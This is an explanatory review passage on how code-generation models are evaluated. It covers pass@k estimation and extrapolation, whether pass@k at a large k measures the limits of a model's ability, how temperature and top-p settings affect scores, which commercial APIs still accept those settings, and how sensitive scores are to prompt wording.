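Sampling ten thousand attempts per problem takes a lot of compute, so researchers want to predict pass@1000 from a few dozen. The simplest method plots the estimated failure rates, or the negative logarithms of pass@k, on logarithmic axes and extends a straight line through them. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) lists several faults in this method. The points on the curve come from the same samples, so they are not independent. For a problem with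 both successes and failures, the estimate of pass@1 determines the estimate of pass@10. The points also differ in how noisy they are, and the power law that the line assumes may not yet hold at small k. Some of the fitted lines predicted success rates above 100%.

Their alternative models the problems instead of the curve, assuming that the success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, which lies between 0 and 1 and whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. A problem with success probability p produces a binomial number of successes, like tosses of a biased coin. The method finds the α and β that make the observed counts most probable, then calculates the average failure rate after k attempts as the product of (β + j)/(α + β + j) for every j from 0 to k − 1. With α = β = 1, the even spread in the table above, the product is 1/(k + 1).

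Kazdan and colleagues also changed the allocation of samples, giving each new one to the problem with the fewest successes so far, or, in a tie, the fewest attempts. At k = 1,000, it makes no difference whether an easy problem has a p of 0.25 or 0.75, since a model will almost certainly solve it. For a simpler estimator, they derived the ideal allocation, which would require knowing every p in advance. At k = 1,000, that allocation gives the most samples to problems with a p of about 1 in 2,000.

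They tested the combined method against records with 10,000 samples per problem, including records for CodeContests. They predicted pass@k for k up to 1,000 from an average of one to 100 samples per problem. Their predictions were generally closer to the measured values than the older methods' predictions were, and for some models the mean squared error was less than a tenth as large.

The improved fit probably matters more than the adaptive sampling, whose separate effect the researchers could not isolate on the real data. In a simulation with 64 problems and 256 samples in total, changing the fitting method reduced the mean squared error from 0.030 to 0.000017. Adaptive sampling reduced it further, to 0.000006. But the simulated probabilities were uniformly distributed, and a uniform distribution is a Beta distribution, so the assumption behind the new fit was exactly right. That assumption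 may be wrong for a real benchmark, in which case the forecast could miss the true value even with unlimited sampling.

Problems that a model never solves are the hardest to fit. A Beta distribution gives no group of problems a success probability of exactly zero, so it implies that the model will solve every problem given enough attempts. *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, ICML 2026) studies forecasts for CodeContests, HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python problems. Its estimators use the results on all the problems to form a prior for each one, then update that prior with the problem's own results. Adding a separate group of problems with zero success probability was particularly informative when many success probabilities were close to zero.

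No fitting method can recover information that the samples do not contain. This is the basis of Singh and Singh's proof, mentioned earlier, about pass@k for k above n. With n samples per problem, the counts of correct samples can be used to estimate the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^n across the benchmark. But pass@k depends on the average of (1 − p)^k, which expands into powers up to p^k, and the counts do not determine the averages of the powers above p^n. Adding problems makes the existing estimates more precise, but estimating the averages of higher powers requires more samples per problem.

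Singh and Singh used data from Brown and colleagues to examine what 16 samples per problem could establish about the results of 1,000 attempts. They removed ordinary sampling noise by assuming an unlimited number of similar problems. For Llama-3-70B on CodeContests, the 16-sample results were compatible with any pass@1000 from 22.5% to 49.7%, while the measured value was 28.7%. On a set of mathematics problems, the compatible failure rates for the same model ranged from 0.003% to 7.6%, a factor of 2,612.

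With 64 samples per problem, the CodeContests range shrank to almost zero width, partly because the calculation assumed a success probability of exactly zero for the 87 problems without a success. Giving each of them a small positive probability instead moved the reference value for pass@1000 to about 32%. The ranges also leave out the uncertainty that comes from real benchmarks having a limited number of problems.

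Singh and Singh say their result does not refute forecasts based on a Beta distribution or a power law. Such a forecast can be useful if it predicts results that were not used in the fit, but its accuracy then supports the assumed shape as well as the data. Under the small-positive-probability convention, the Beta forecast of pass@1000 on CodeContests was 27.7%, about four points too low. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the forecast failure rate was 0.001%, while the reference value was 0.21%. That error barely changes the estimated success rate, but it understates the risk of a rare failure by a factor of about 200. Singh and Singh recommend publishing the range that the data allow alongside any such forecast.

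### Does a very large k show the limit of a model's ability?

Some researchers use pass@k at a large k to measure what a model is capable of at all. This use became contentious after *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied it to models before and after reinforcement learning. This kind of training has a model attempt many problems, scores the attempts with an automatic check such as a set of unit tests, and makes successful answers more likely.

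The trained models did better on a single attempt, but as k rose into the tens or hundreds, their base models caught up and overtook them. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made existing solutions easier to find without adding new abilities, and had left the models unable to solve some problems they could solve before. Milletarì and Kundu's results on business tasks, where average success rose but pass@20 barely changed, are consistent with the first part of that conclusion.

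Most of the evidence came from mathematics, but Yue and colleagues reported the same pattern in code. They compared CodeR1-Zero, trained on about 12,000 programming problems, with the instruction-tuned Qwen model it started from. Their tests included 279 recent contest problems from LiveCodeBench, and they list which problems each model solved among numbers 400 to 450 of that benchmark. The starting model solved 23 of these at least once. The trained model solved 20, all but one of which the starting model had also solved. The difference is too small to establish that training reduced the model's ability, but the large overlap suggests that training added few new solutions.

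The gaps in mathematics were also small at first. On 821 competition problems, the starting model had a pass@256 of 69.1%, and versions trained with six algorithms scored between 67.0% and 69.7%, with three of them slightly above the starting model. Longer training with one of the algorithms, GRPO, gives clearer evidence of a loss. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose from 25.1% to 28.3% while pass@256 fell from 68.3% to 63.9%.

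A possible explanation is that training makes a model's answers more alike, so extra attempts repeat the same mistakes. Yue and colleagues raised the temperature of trained models until their output was about as varied as that of the starting models. This helped slightly but did not close the gap.

In *Beyond Pass@k: Breadth-Depth Metrics for Reasoning Boundaries*, Drăgoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) doubted that successes at very large k reflect ability. They looked at a test set of probability questions that had only 30 different answers. A model that picked one of those 30 at random would have a pass@1 of 3% and a pass@100 of 97%. The starting model reached 100% after 8,192 attempts.

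A measure called Cover@τ gives the share of problems on which a model's success probability is at least τ. Pass@k is an average of Cover@τ over all thresholds, with weights of k(1 − τ)^(k − 1). For k = 1, every threshold counts equally. For k = 1,000, more than 99.9% of the weight falls on thresholds below 0.01, so the score barely measures whether the model solves a problem often. Across five kinds of mathematics task, a model solved 14.9% of the problems at least a fifth of the time and 1.1% at least four-fifths of the time before training with GRPO. After training, the figures were 22.7% and 12.0%.

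Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection about guessing. They read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the starting model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. They also argued that guessing almost never passes a full set of unit tests. A program has to produce the right output for many inputs, so the 30-answer example does not apply to most coding problems.

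Weak tests are a more serious concern for code. If one wrong program in a thousand passes a problem's tests, a model that can't solve the problem still has a 63% chance of being credited with a solution within 1,000 attempts. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found such false passes on HumanEval and MBPP, where the tests cover only part of the required behavior. False passes are less of a concern for Yue and colleagues' coding results, because they used LiveCodeBench and HumanEval+, which has more tests than HumanEval.

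Scores can also depend on luck when tests reject correct programs. Brown and colleagues ran known correct solutions through the CodeContests tests and found that, for 35 of 122 problems, the tests rejected at least one solution, often because they accepted only one of several valid outputs. On those problems, repeated sampling partly measures how many attempts a model needs to produce the expected output. On SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had tests that could pass a program on one run and fail it on another, though leaving those problems out hardly changed the results.

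Even with perfect tests, pass@k at a large k cannot show the absolute limit of a model's ability. If a model gives every possible program a nonzero probability, its pass@k approaches 100% as k grows. Yue and colleagues acknowledged this but argued that budgets of 128 or 1,024 attempts are realistic. The budget determines how rare a success can be and still count as an ability. A team that can automatically check a thousand programs can reasonably count a success rate of 1 in 500 as an ability. For a programmer who reads only the first answer, reinforcement learning that raises this rate to 1 in 5 has, in practice, added a new ability.

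The apparent limit on what a model can solve also depends on its settings. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) tested a model on 50 hard mathematics problems, with 192 attempts at each, and counted a problem as solved only if the reasoning was correct too. In one version of this test, the model solved 10% of the problems with its thinking mode off and 50% with it on, before any reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, it solved 52% with thinking off. Compared with the original 10%, the training seems to have greatly expanded what the model can do, but it added almost nothing beyond what switching on the thinking mode would have provided.

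## Temperature and top-p

Evaluators could change their results through the sampling settings, mainly temperature and top-p, long before models had a thinking mode. With the same model and prompt, these settings change the probability of each next token, and therefore the probability that a sample succeeds.

### From scores to probabilities

At each step, a model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. At temperature T, the token with score z_i has the probability

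p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over all the tokens, so that the probabilities add up to 1. For a vocabulary of just three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the formula gives:

| Score | T = 0.2 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.993 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0.00005 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

The first token is 2.7 times as likely as the second at T = 1, 148 times as likely at T = 0.2 and 1.6 times as likely at T = 2. A temperature of 0 would mean dividing by zero, so software uses greedy decoding instead.

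Top-p removes the least likely tokens. The software goes through the tokens from most to least likely and keeps them until their probabilities add up to at least p. With T = 1 and a top-p of 0.9, the first token reaches only 0.67 and the first two reach 0.91, so the software drops the third and rescales the other two to 0.73 and 0.27. A related setting, top-k, keeps a fixed number of tokens. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, these settings change the probabilities deterministically, and the software uses a random number generator only when it then draws a token.

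*Hot or Cold?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual order, in which the software applies temperature first and top-p second. The effect of a given top-p therefore depends on the temperature. At T = 2, the first two tokens in the example have a combined probability of only 0.81, so a top-p of 0.9 keeps all three. At T = 0.2, the first token alone exceeds 0.9, so it is always chosen.

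Some evaluations are closer to greedy decoding than their settings suggest. Zhang and Kothari set top-p to 0.95 for all six of their models to allow a broader choice of tokens, and set the temperature to 0.1 for stability. At that temperature, the high top-p can have done little to broaden the choice. If a model divides its probability between two tokens, for example, top-p keeps the less likely one only if its probability was above about 43% before the temperature was applied.

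### Accuracy and variety

Low temperatures tend to give the best pass@1, and higher ones the best pass@k for large k. Suppose, for example, that a benchmark has three problems, each of which depends on one choice between a right and a wrong approach. At T = 1, the model gives the right approach a probability of 0.9 on two of the problems and 0.1 on the third. Its pass@1 is 0.63 and its pass@10 is 0.88. At T = 0.2, it almost always takes the approach it already favors, so it almost always solves the first two problems and almost never solves the third. Pass@1 rises to 0.67, but pass@10 falls to 0.67 because further attempts at the third problem repeat the same mistake.

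Lowering the temperature raised pass@1 here because the model's most likely approach was right on most of the problems. If it had been wrong on most of them, a low temperature would have reduced pass@1 too.

Programs also contain many steps where only one token is correct, such as a closing bracket or the name of an existing variable. Variety doesn't help at these steps, and the risk of an error grows with the length of the program. If each of 100 such steps has a 1% chance of producing a token that breaks the program, only 37% of programs avoid such an error. Reducing the chance to 0.1% raises the share to 90%. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) describes the choice of temperature as a trade-off between exploring more solutions and producing more completely wrong ones.

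Chen and colleagues measured this trade-off in 2021 by testing a Codex model with 679 million parameters on HumanEval. With top-p fixed at 0.95, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. These values are specific to that early and very small model.

In *Piloting Copilot and Codex*, Döderlein, Khelladi and colleagues (2022) ran a larger experiment on a later Codex model, code-davinci-002. They drew 100 samples for each HumanEval problem at six temperatures from 0 to 1, with several versions of the prompt. The table shows their results, in percent, for a version that ended the problem description with the word "Complexity" and had the model complete the comment before writing any code.

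| Temperature | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0 | 52.7 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| 0.2 | 50.0 | 72.5 | 86.0 |
| 0.4 | 46.5 | 78.0 | 91.5 |
| 0.6 | 43.0 | 81.9 | 97.0 |
| 1.0 | 22.9 | 70.7 | 96.3 |

At temperature 0, a hundred attempts solved hardly more problems than one did. In theory they should have solved no more, but even greedy decoding can vary slightly in practice. Raising the temperature to 0.6 lowered pass@1 by about 10 points and raised pass@100 by 41. Between 0.6 and 1.0, errors began to dominate. Pass@1 fell by almost half and pass@10 by 11 points, but a hundred attempts were still enough to make up for the bad samples.

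Low temperatures also gave the best results when Döderlein and colleagues submitted one program in each of six languages for each of 300 LeetCode problems. In JavaScript, Codex solved 32.3% of the problems at its default temperature of 1 and 70.3% at 0.

### Comparing models at their best temperatures

An evaluator comparing two models can use the same temperature for both or tune it separately for each. A shared temperature can by itself determine which model ranks higher. At its default settings, Codex solved 22.4% of the HumanEval problems with the original prompt, while GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on a model from the same family, solved 31.1%. Users cannot see or change Copilot's settings, so Döderlein and colleagues could adjust only those of Codex. At a temperature of 0.2, Codex scored 38.8% and overtook Copilot, so the first comparison had mostly reflected each company's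 choice of defaults.

Chen and colleagues chose a separate temperature for each number of attempts, k, in their main curve for Codex. The curve therefore shows what a user could achieve by adjusting the temperature to the number of attempts planned. If one model's temperature is tuned for each k and another's is fixed, the first model has an advantage at every k except those where the fixed temperature happens to be best.

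The number of temperatures tried also affects the reported score. Chen and colleagues reported the best result from three temperatures for GPT-Neo, an open model, and the best from two for GPT-J. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, and the bias grows with the number of scores. Suppose a model does equally well at three temperatures, and an evaluator draws one sample for each of 164 problems. If the variance p(1 − p) averages 0.1 per problem, each score has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and the best of the three overstates the true pass@1 by about 2 points on average. The best of two overstates it by about 1.4. With 200 samples per problem, the number Chen and colleagues used for Codex, the bias in pass@1 falls below 0.2 points. Choosing the temperature on a separate set of problems removes the bias.

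The effect of selection is much larger when evaluators choose a temperature for each problem after seeing the results. With the original prompt, Döderlein and colleagues got a pass@1 of 50.2% this way, compared with 38.8% at a constant temperature of 0.2. This method uses greedy decoding where the greedy program is correct and a higher temperature where it is wrong. A user can't choose this way without already knowing which programs pass, and Döderlein and colleagues call the result an upper bound.

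### Experiments on later models

The large effect of temperature on Codex did not reappear in a study of GPT-4o. In *Studying How Configurations Impact Code Generation in LLMs*, Donato, Mariani and colleagues (2025) collected 548 Java methods that programmers had added to popular GitHub projects after the model's training data ended. GPT-4o received a method's first line, its documentation and the rest of the class, and had to write the body. A program passed if it compiled and satisfied the project's own tests, which covered 97.4% of the original code on average. Donato and colleagues made each request ten times at temperatures of 0, 0.8, 1.2 and 2.0, with top-p at 0.95.

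The share of programs that passed rose only from 36.4% at temperature 0 to 37.7% at 2.0, but the number of methods solved at least once in ten attempts also increased, and was highest at 1.2. For example, GPT-4o failed all ten times at temperature 0 to write a short function that checks whether the rows of a matrix differ in length, making some of the same mistakes each time. It succeeded at 1.2 and 2.0. More varied output therefore helped over many attempts, as expected, without the usual loss on a single attempt.

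Top-p is one likely reason for the difference from Codex. Döderlein and colleagues left it at 1, which removes no tokens, because OpenAI advised against changing temperature and top-p together. *PennyCoder* (2025) shows how much top-p can matter. It tests a model specialized in code for PennyLane, a quantum computing library, on 264 tasks with nine combinations of the two settings. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

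| Temperature | top-p 0 | top-p 0.5 | top-p 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 42.4 | 42.4 | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 42.4 | 44.3 | 37.9 |
| 1 | 38.6 | 33.3 | 5.7 |

At a temperature of 1, the model solved 15 tasks without a top-p cut-off and 88 with a top-p of 0.5. *PennyCoder* recommends setting both temperature and top-p to 0.5, but that combination solved only five more tasks than greedy decoding, which is too few to establish a difference.

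Training probably matters too. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers more alike, and temperature has less effect when one token is far more likely than the rest. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) also reports that temperatures up to 1 made little difference for a current open model, Qwen3.8-27B in thinking mode. On 175 LiveCodeBench problems with two samples each, the model's pass@1 stayed between 61% and 64%, whichever rule was used to cut off unlikely tokens.

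Above a temperature of 1, the choice of rule mattered. At 1.3, the model scored 51% with a top-p of 0.95 and 63% with several newer rules. Top-p fails here because the vocabulary is so large. Suppose a model gives the only acceptable token a probability of 0.999 and divides the rest equally among a thousand wrong tokens, giving each a probability of one in a million. At a temperature of 1, a top-p of 0.95 removes every wrong token. At a temperature of 2, each wrong token is a thousandth as likely as the right one, so the right token's probability falls to 0.5 and the wrong tokens share the other half. A top-p of 0.95 then keeps about 900 wrong tokens. One of the newer rules, min-p, drops any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the highest. If that fraction were a tenth, min-p would still remove all thousand wrong tokens.

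An agent takes far more steps, and this can go wrong at any of them. At a temperature of 2, a smaller Qwen model using top-p resolved none of 100 software issues. Surprisingly, GPT-4o's score held steady at the same temperature, and Donato and colleagues' experiment does not explain why.

Some experiments find little effect because they cover a narrow range. The system in *AlignCoder* (2026) samples four candidate completions to help find relevant code in a large project. Varying the temperature between 0.6 and 0.85, or top-p between 0.7 and 0.95, barely changed the results in most configurations. One of the larger changes was a 2.4% drop in exact matches. Rydén, Schiller and colleagues (2024) varied the two settings on open models in *LLMSecCode* and found differences of more than 10%.

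### A puzzling result for top-p

Donato and colleagues concluded that top-p matters much more than temperature. With the temperature at 1.2 and five requests per method, 37.6% of the programs passed at a top-p of 0.95, 40.0% at 0.5 and 49.3% at 0. They recommended a temperature of 1.2, a top-p of 0 and at least five repetitions.

A top-p of 0 leaves only the most likely token, so it should be equivalent to greedy decoding at any temperature. GPT-4o should then have scored close to the 36.4% it scored at temperature 0, and repeating the request should have gained almost nothing. Instead, 217 methods passed only with a top-p of 0, and repeating the request kept adding more passes. The *PennyCoder* results fit this definition better. A top-p of 0 solved exactly as many tasks as greedy decoding at a temperature of 0.5, but ten fewer at a temperature of 1.

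Donato and colleagues do not explain the mismatch. Most of the improvement came from a fall in the share of programs that did not compile, from 49.7% to 36.3%. OpenAI's servers may have treated a value of 0 as a special case, or the model or the processing of its answers may have changed between batches. The result is weak evidence for a low top-p until someone reproduces it, and the recommendation to repeat requests is hard to justify at a setting that should give the same answer every time.

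### Changing the temperature within a program

A constant temperature applies equally to a closing bracket and to the choice of an algorithm. To find where variety is useful, Zhu and colleagues measured how well a model called CodeGen predicted each token of correct programs. The hardest tokens to predict were usually at the start of a code block, where a loop, a condition or something else could come next. On HumanEval, the first token of a block was on average harder to predict than about 80% of the tokens in the same program.

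The AdapT sampling method uses one temperature for the first token of each block of code and a lower one everywhere else. With temperatures of 0.8 and 0.6, it raised the pass@15 of CodeGeeX, a 13-billion-parameter model, to 40.9% on HumanEval, from 36.0% at the best constant temperature in the main comparison. The programs also contained fewer syntax errors, which fits the idea that high temperatures cause errors mostly where the next token is easy to predict.

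The gain was much less consistent across the other tests. For three models on HumanEval and MBPP, AdapT's advantage in pass@15 over the best constant temperature ranged from 0 to 4.9 points. Zhu and colleagues chose AdapT's two temperatures by experiment for each model and benchmark, so some of the advantage may come from a finer search. They also drew only 15 samples per problem, so pass@15 shows only whether at least one of them passed. AdapT solved 67 problems with fifteen attempts at each, while greedy decoding solved 31 with one attempt at each.

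### Greedy and sampled scores

Papers often use the name pass@1 for two different measurements, the score from one greedy program per problem and the average score over random samples. Suppose the first token of an answer determines which algorithm the program uses. The model gives a probability of 0.4 to a token that leads to a wrong program and 0.3 to each of two tokens that lead to correct ones. Greedy decoding fails every time, but sampling at T = 1 succeeds 60% of the time. If instead the 0.4 token led to the only correct program, greedy decoding would always succeed and sampling would succeed 40% of the time.

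A greedy score is the share of problems for which the program produced by greedy decoding is correct. Sampled pass@1 is the average probability that a program sampled at a given temperature is correct. Either can be higher. Zhu and colleagues compared greedy decoding with sampling at the best constant temperature for three models on two benchmarks. Each method scored higher in three of the six cases, always by less than 2 percentage points. On HumanEval, for example, CodeGen scored 23.8% with greedy decoding and 22.2% with sampling, but on MBPP it scored 24.0% with greedy decoding and 24.6% with sampling.

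Greedy decoding needs only one program per problem and removes most of the random variation between runs, but it does not show how much a user's results will vary. If decoding is perfectly greedy, pass@10 and pass^10 both equal pass@1, whatever the model would do at the temperature its users get. A greedy score is most useful for estimating the results of a product that also uses greedy decoding. For a chat assistant that samples its answers, the average score over several samples at the assistant's own settings is a better estimate.

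### Which current models accept these settings

Evaluators can no longer choose the temperature of many commercial models. The table below shows the situation in late 2026. It draws on OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* and OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. The information on the Gemini models comes from an article about Google's migration guide, published on the developer Vincent Schmalbach's website.

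| Model | Temperature and top-p |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Unsupported |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Unsupported unless reasoning is off |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 | Users must omit them, and some values cause an error |
| Claude Sonnet 5, through OpenRouter | No effect, and no error |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | No effect |

The restrictions arrived in stages. In 2025, Anthropic still let users of Claude Sonnet 4.5 set either temperature or top-p, though not both. Claude Opus 4.7 later stopped accepting either, according to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Google's older Gemini models accept temperatures from 0 to 2, with a default of 1, as Google Cloud documents. A sample request in Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* sets a temperature of 0 and a top-p of 0.95 for Gemini 3.5 Flash,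 so that model's interface apparently still takes both. (With the temperature at 0, the top-p in that request should make no difference.)

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, have no such limits, because evaluators run the sampling software themselves. Most new experiments on temperature therefore use open-weight models such as Qwen.

An evaluator can't request a greedy answer from GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, or raise their temperature to improve pass@100. The evaluator can only measure the success probability at the company's sampling settings, by repeating the request. That probability is relevant to customers, who get the same settings. But comparing it with an open model's score at temperature 0 means comparing a sampled score with a greedy one.

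Reasoning effort is usually the setting that evaluators can still choose, and so have to report. *Multi-LCB* (2026), a benchmark of contest problems in twelve programming languages, reports both temperature and reasoning effort for open models. It gives separate results for temperatures of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, and includes the effort level in the model's name in each table. At a temperature of 0.2, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B had an average pass@10 of 71.7% at low effort and 86.2% at medium effort.

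An API may ignore a setting without returning an error, which can make a published description of a method wrong. Suppose an evaluator sends Claude Sonnet 5 a temperature of 0 through OpenRouter. The request succeeds, but the model samples its answers as usual. The evaluator may then describe the result as greedy and consider one attempt per problem sufficient. To check whether the setting works, an evaluator can ask for a random word many times at temperature 0 and again at 1. If the answers vary just as much at 0, the setting probably has no effect.

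## Prompt wording

Even when a company fixes the temperature, the evaluator chooses the prompt's wording. In 2022, a small change to that wording could determine whether GitHub Copilot solved a problem. One HumanEval problem asks for the largest even number between two given numbers, but Copilot's program returned the smallest. Döderlein and colleagues then added the sentence "Write a quick algorithm to solve this problem", which contains no information about the problem, and Copilot wrote a correct program. When they removed the worked examples from the prompt, the program was wrong again. Copilot produced only one program per prompt, so some of these differences may have been due to chance.

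### Rewording and added help

The extra sentence did not change the task. Typos, synonyms, paraphrases and format changes don't either, so a robust model should score about the same with or without them. Worked examples, however, give the model information about what the program should do. A clearer specification or a hint also adds information, and an instruction to reason step by step changes how the model approaches the problem. A higher score after such help reflects an easier task or a better method, and is little evidence of sensitivity to wording. The prompt engineering in studies of university courses at Durham and EPFL added this kind of help.

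The distinction can be unclear. *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs* (Yang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of software that replaces "consecutive" with "sequent", which a careful reader might misunderstand. Prompts for code also contain names that carry meaning. *StudentEval* (Babe, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) gave Codex only the first line of each of 48 functions, with no description. Codex solved a problem named `exp` 92.5% of the time, compared with an average of 5.2%. Renaming that function would remove almost the whole specification.

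### Variation between prompts and between samples

Suppose that a problem has many equally reasonable wordings, and that a model's success probability with wording j is p_j. An evaluator picks a wording at random, draws one sample and records 1 for a correct program or 0 for a wrong one. The variance of that result has two parts:

variance of one result = Var(p_j) + average of p_j(1 − p_j)

The first part is the variation between wordings, and the second is the variation between samples from the same wording. If the evaluator uses m wordings and draws n samples from each, the variance of the average score is:

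variance of the score = Var(p_j) / m + average of p_j(1 − p_j) / (m × n)

Drawing more samples per wording shrinks only the second term. For example, if equal shares of the wordings have success probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the average is 0.6, the variance between wordings is 0.05, and the average variance between samples is 0.19. The table shows how far a score typically is from 0.6.

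| Wordings | Samples per wording | Variance | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.240 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.052 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.007 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.05 |

The last three rows all use 100 samples. With a single wording, even a million samples would leave the standard deviation at 0.22, and the evaluator would have no warning of the problem. If the chosen wording has a success probability of 0.9, 100 samples give a score near 0.90 with a standard error of 0.03. That score is ten standard errors above the average over wordings, even though the small standard error makes it look precise.

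If each problem in a benchmark has its own wording, lucky and unlucky wordings partly cancel out. With 164 problems like this one, the standard deviation due to wording would fall from 0.22 to about 0.017. An instruction that appears in every prompt, such as one that assigns the model a role, can raise or lower the score on most problems, and adding problems does not remove that effect.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) applied a similar split to eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. They made small changes to the questions and divided the variance in correctness into differences between questions and differences between versions of the same question. Differences between versions accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open models, and more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

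These shares are upper limits on the effect of wording, because each version of a question was run only once. If a model had a 50% chance of answering any question correctly, whatever the wording, its results would still differ at random between versions, and the calculation would attribute almost all the variance to the prompts. Romanou and colleagues assume that their nearly deterministic decoding makes such randomness negligible, but they note that models accessed through a company's interface may still vary. Running each version a second time would have measured this randomness.

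### Experiments on reworded programming tasks

In *Code Roulette*, Paleyes, Sendyka and colleagues (2026) repeated each request five times at temperature 0. They tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B on three sets of tasks: 20 old LeetCode problems, 20 that LeetCode published in March 2025 (after the models' training data ended), and 22 open-ended tasks of their own. They added typos to a growing share of the characters, replaced a growing share of the words with synonyms, or had Gemini paraphrase the prompt. They scored how similar the resulting programs were in structure to those from the original prompt, from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical).

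Typos changed the programs most. Similarity fell quickly until about 60% of the characters were wrong, by which point the prompts were practically unreadable, and then levelled off near 0.3. Replacing words with synonyms caused a sharp initial drop and little further change. Even with every eligible word replaced, similarity stayed just below 0.5 for Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini and above 0.6 for Gemini.

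The type of task also mattered. Programs for the old LeetCode problems changed least, probably because the models had seen those problems in training and could recognize them from a few intact words. Similarity fell below 0.5 on the new LeetCode problems only after more than half of the prompt was changed, while a 10% change was enough on the original tasks. But programs for the original tasks had a similarity of only 0.7 even when the prompt was identical, so part of the difference came from variation between samples. Some variety is also reasonable when a task has no single right answer.

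Paleyes and colleagues did not check whether any of the programs worked. Two correct programs can have very different structures, and one wrong character can break a program while hardly changing its structure. Their results therefore matter to a team that wants consistent code to review and maintain, but do not show how wording affects a benchmark score.

Yang and colleagues measured the percentage of HumanEval problems that models, including some of the strongest of 2025, solved when the prompt wording changed. They added keyboard typos, replaced words with synonyms, or had a large Qwen model paraphrase the text while keeping variable names and examples intact.

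| Model | Original | Typos | Synonyms | Paraphrase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.2 | 95.1 | 97.6 | 94.5 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 87.8 | 92.7 | 96.3 |
| GPT-5-Codex | 97.6 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 97.6 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 85.4 | 84.1 | 90.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95.7 | 85.4 | 87.8 | 73.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 91.5 | 79.9 | 81.7 | 69.5 |

Each problem is worth 0.6 points, so Claude's loss from synonyms equals one problem and GPT-5's loss from typos equals 16. The typos affected about a third of the words, far more than in most real requests. The paraphrase column is more relevant to a programmer who types reasonably carefully, and the four closed models lost between 0 and 3.7 points there.

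The open models' much larger losses under paraphrase are hard to interpret. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Qwen3-Coder-30B and Qwen3-Next-80B all scored 69.5% after paraphrasing, although their original scores ranged from 91.5% to 94.5%. On MBPP, paraphrasing lowered the same models' scores by at most 3 points. The identical scores suggest a shared fault in how the experiment processed the paraphrased prompts or the answers to them, though they could be a coincidence.

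*Brittlebench* reports even larger losses. On HumanEval, typos, split words, extra spaces and similar changes cut Qwen-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. Padding the prompt with spaces, quotation marks or blank lines lowered their scores by 6.5 and 10.8 points, respectively. The models copied errors from the prompts into their programs, producing lines such as `return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`, which Python cannot run.

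These near-zero scores probably overstate the effect of wording. A HumanEval prompt is the beginning of a Python file, so splitting words in it can break the code that the model has to continue. Romanou and colleagues used a language model to check their riskiest changes, and it judged that 99.8% preserved meaning, but the check covered the multiple-choice questions and left out HumanEval. The scores on the original prompts are also suspiciously low, since Yang and colleagues measured 94.5% for Qwen3-Coder-30B, a specialized model of about the same size as Qwen-32B. The *Brittlebench* set-up may therefore have rejected many good programs even with the original prompts.

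Better models are not necessarily more stable when prompts are reworded. *Prompt Stability in Code LLMs* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents PromptSE, a framework in which a language model rewrites HumanEval prompts as if the programmer were, for example, anxious, excited or tired, or had a particular personality and level of experience. Ma and colleagues produced 14,760 variants, 90 for each problem, and drew 16 samples per variant from 14 open models. Their stability score compares performance on the original prompt and the rewrites, and its main version gives more weight to programs to which the model assigned higher probability. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters was more stable than larger models.

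Ma and colleagues concluded that performance and stability are largely independent, based on a rank correlation of −0.433 across the 14 models (p = 0.122). With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.8 and 0.2, so the result does not rule out a strong tendency for better models to be less stable. Their measure of stability could also create such a tendency. A model that fails a problem under every wording counts as perfectly stable on it. A model with a success probability of 0.5 can seem unstable through chance alone, because its pass rate over 16 samples has a standard error of 12.5 points.

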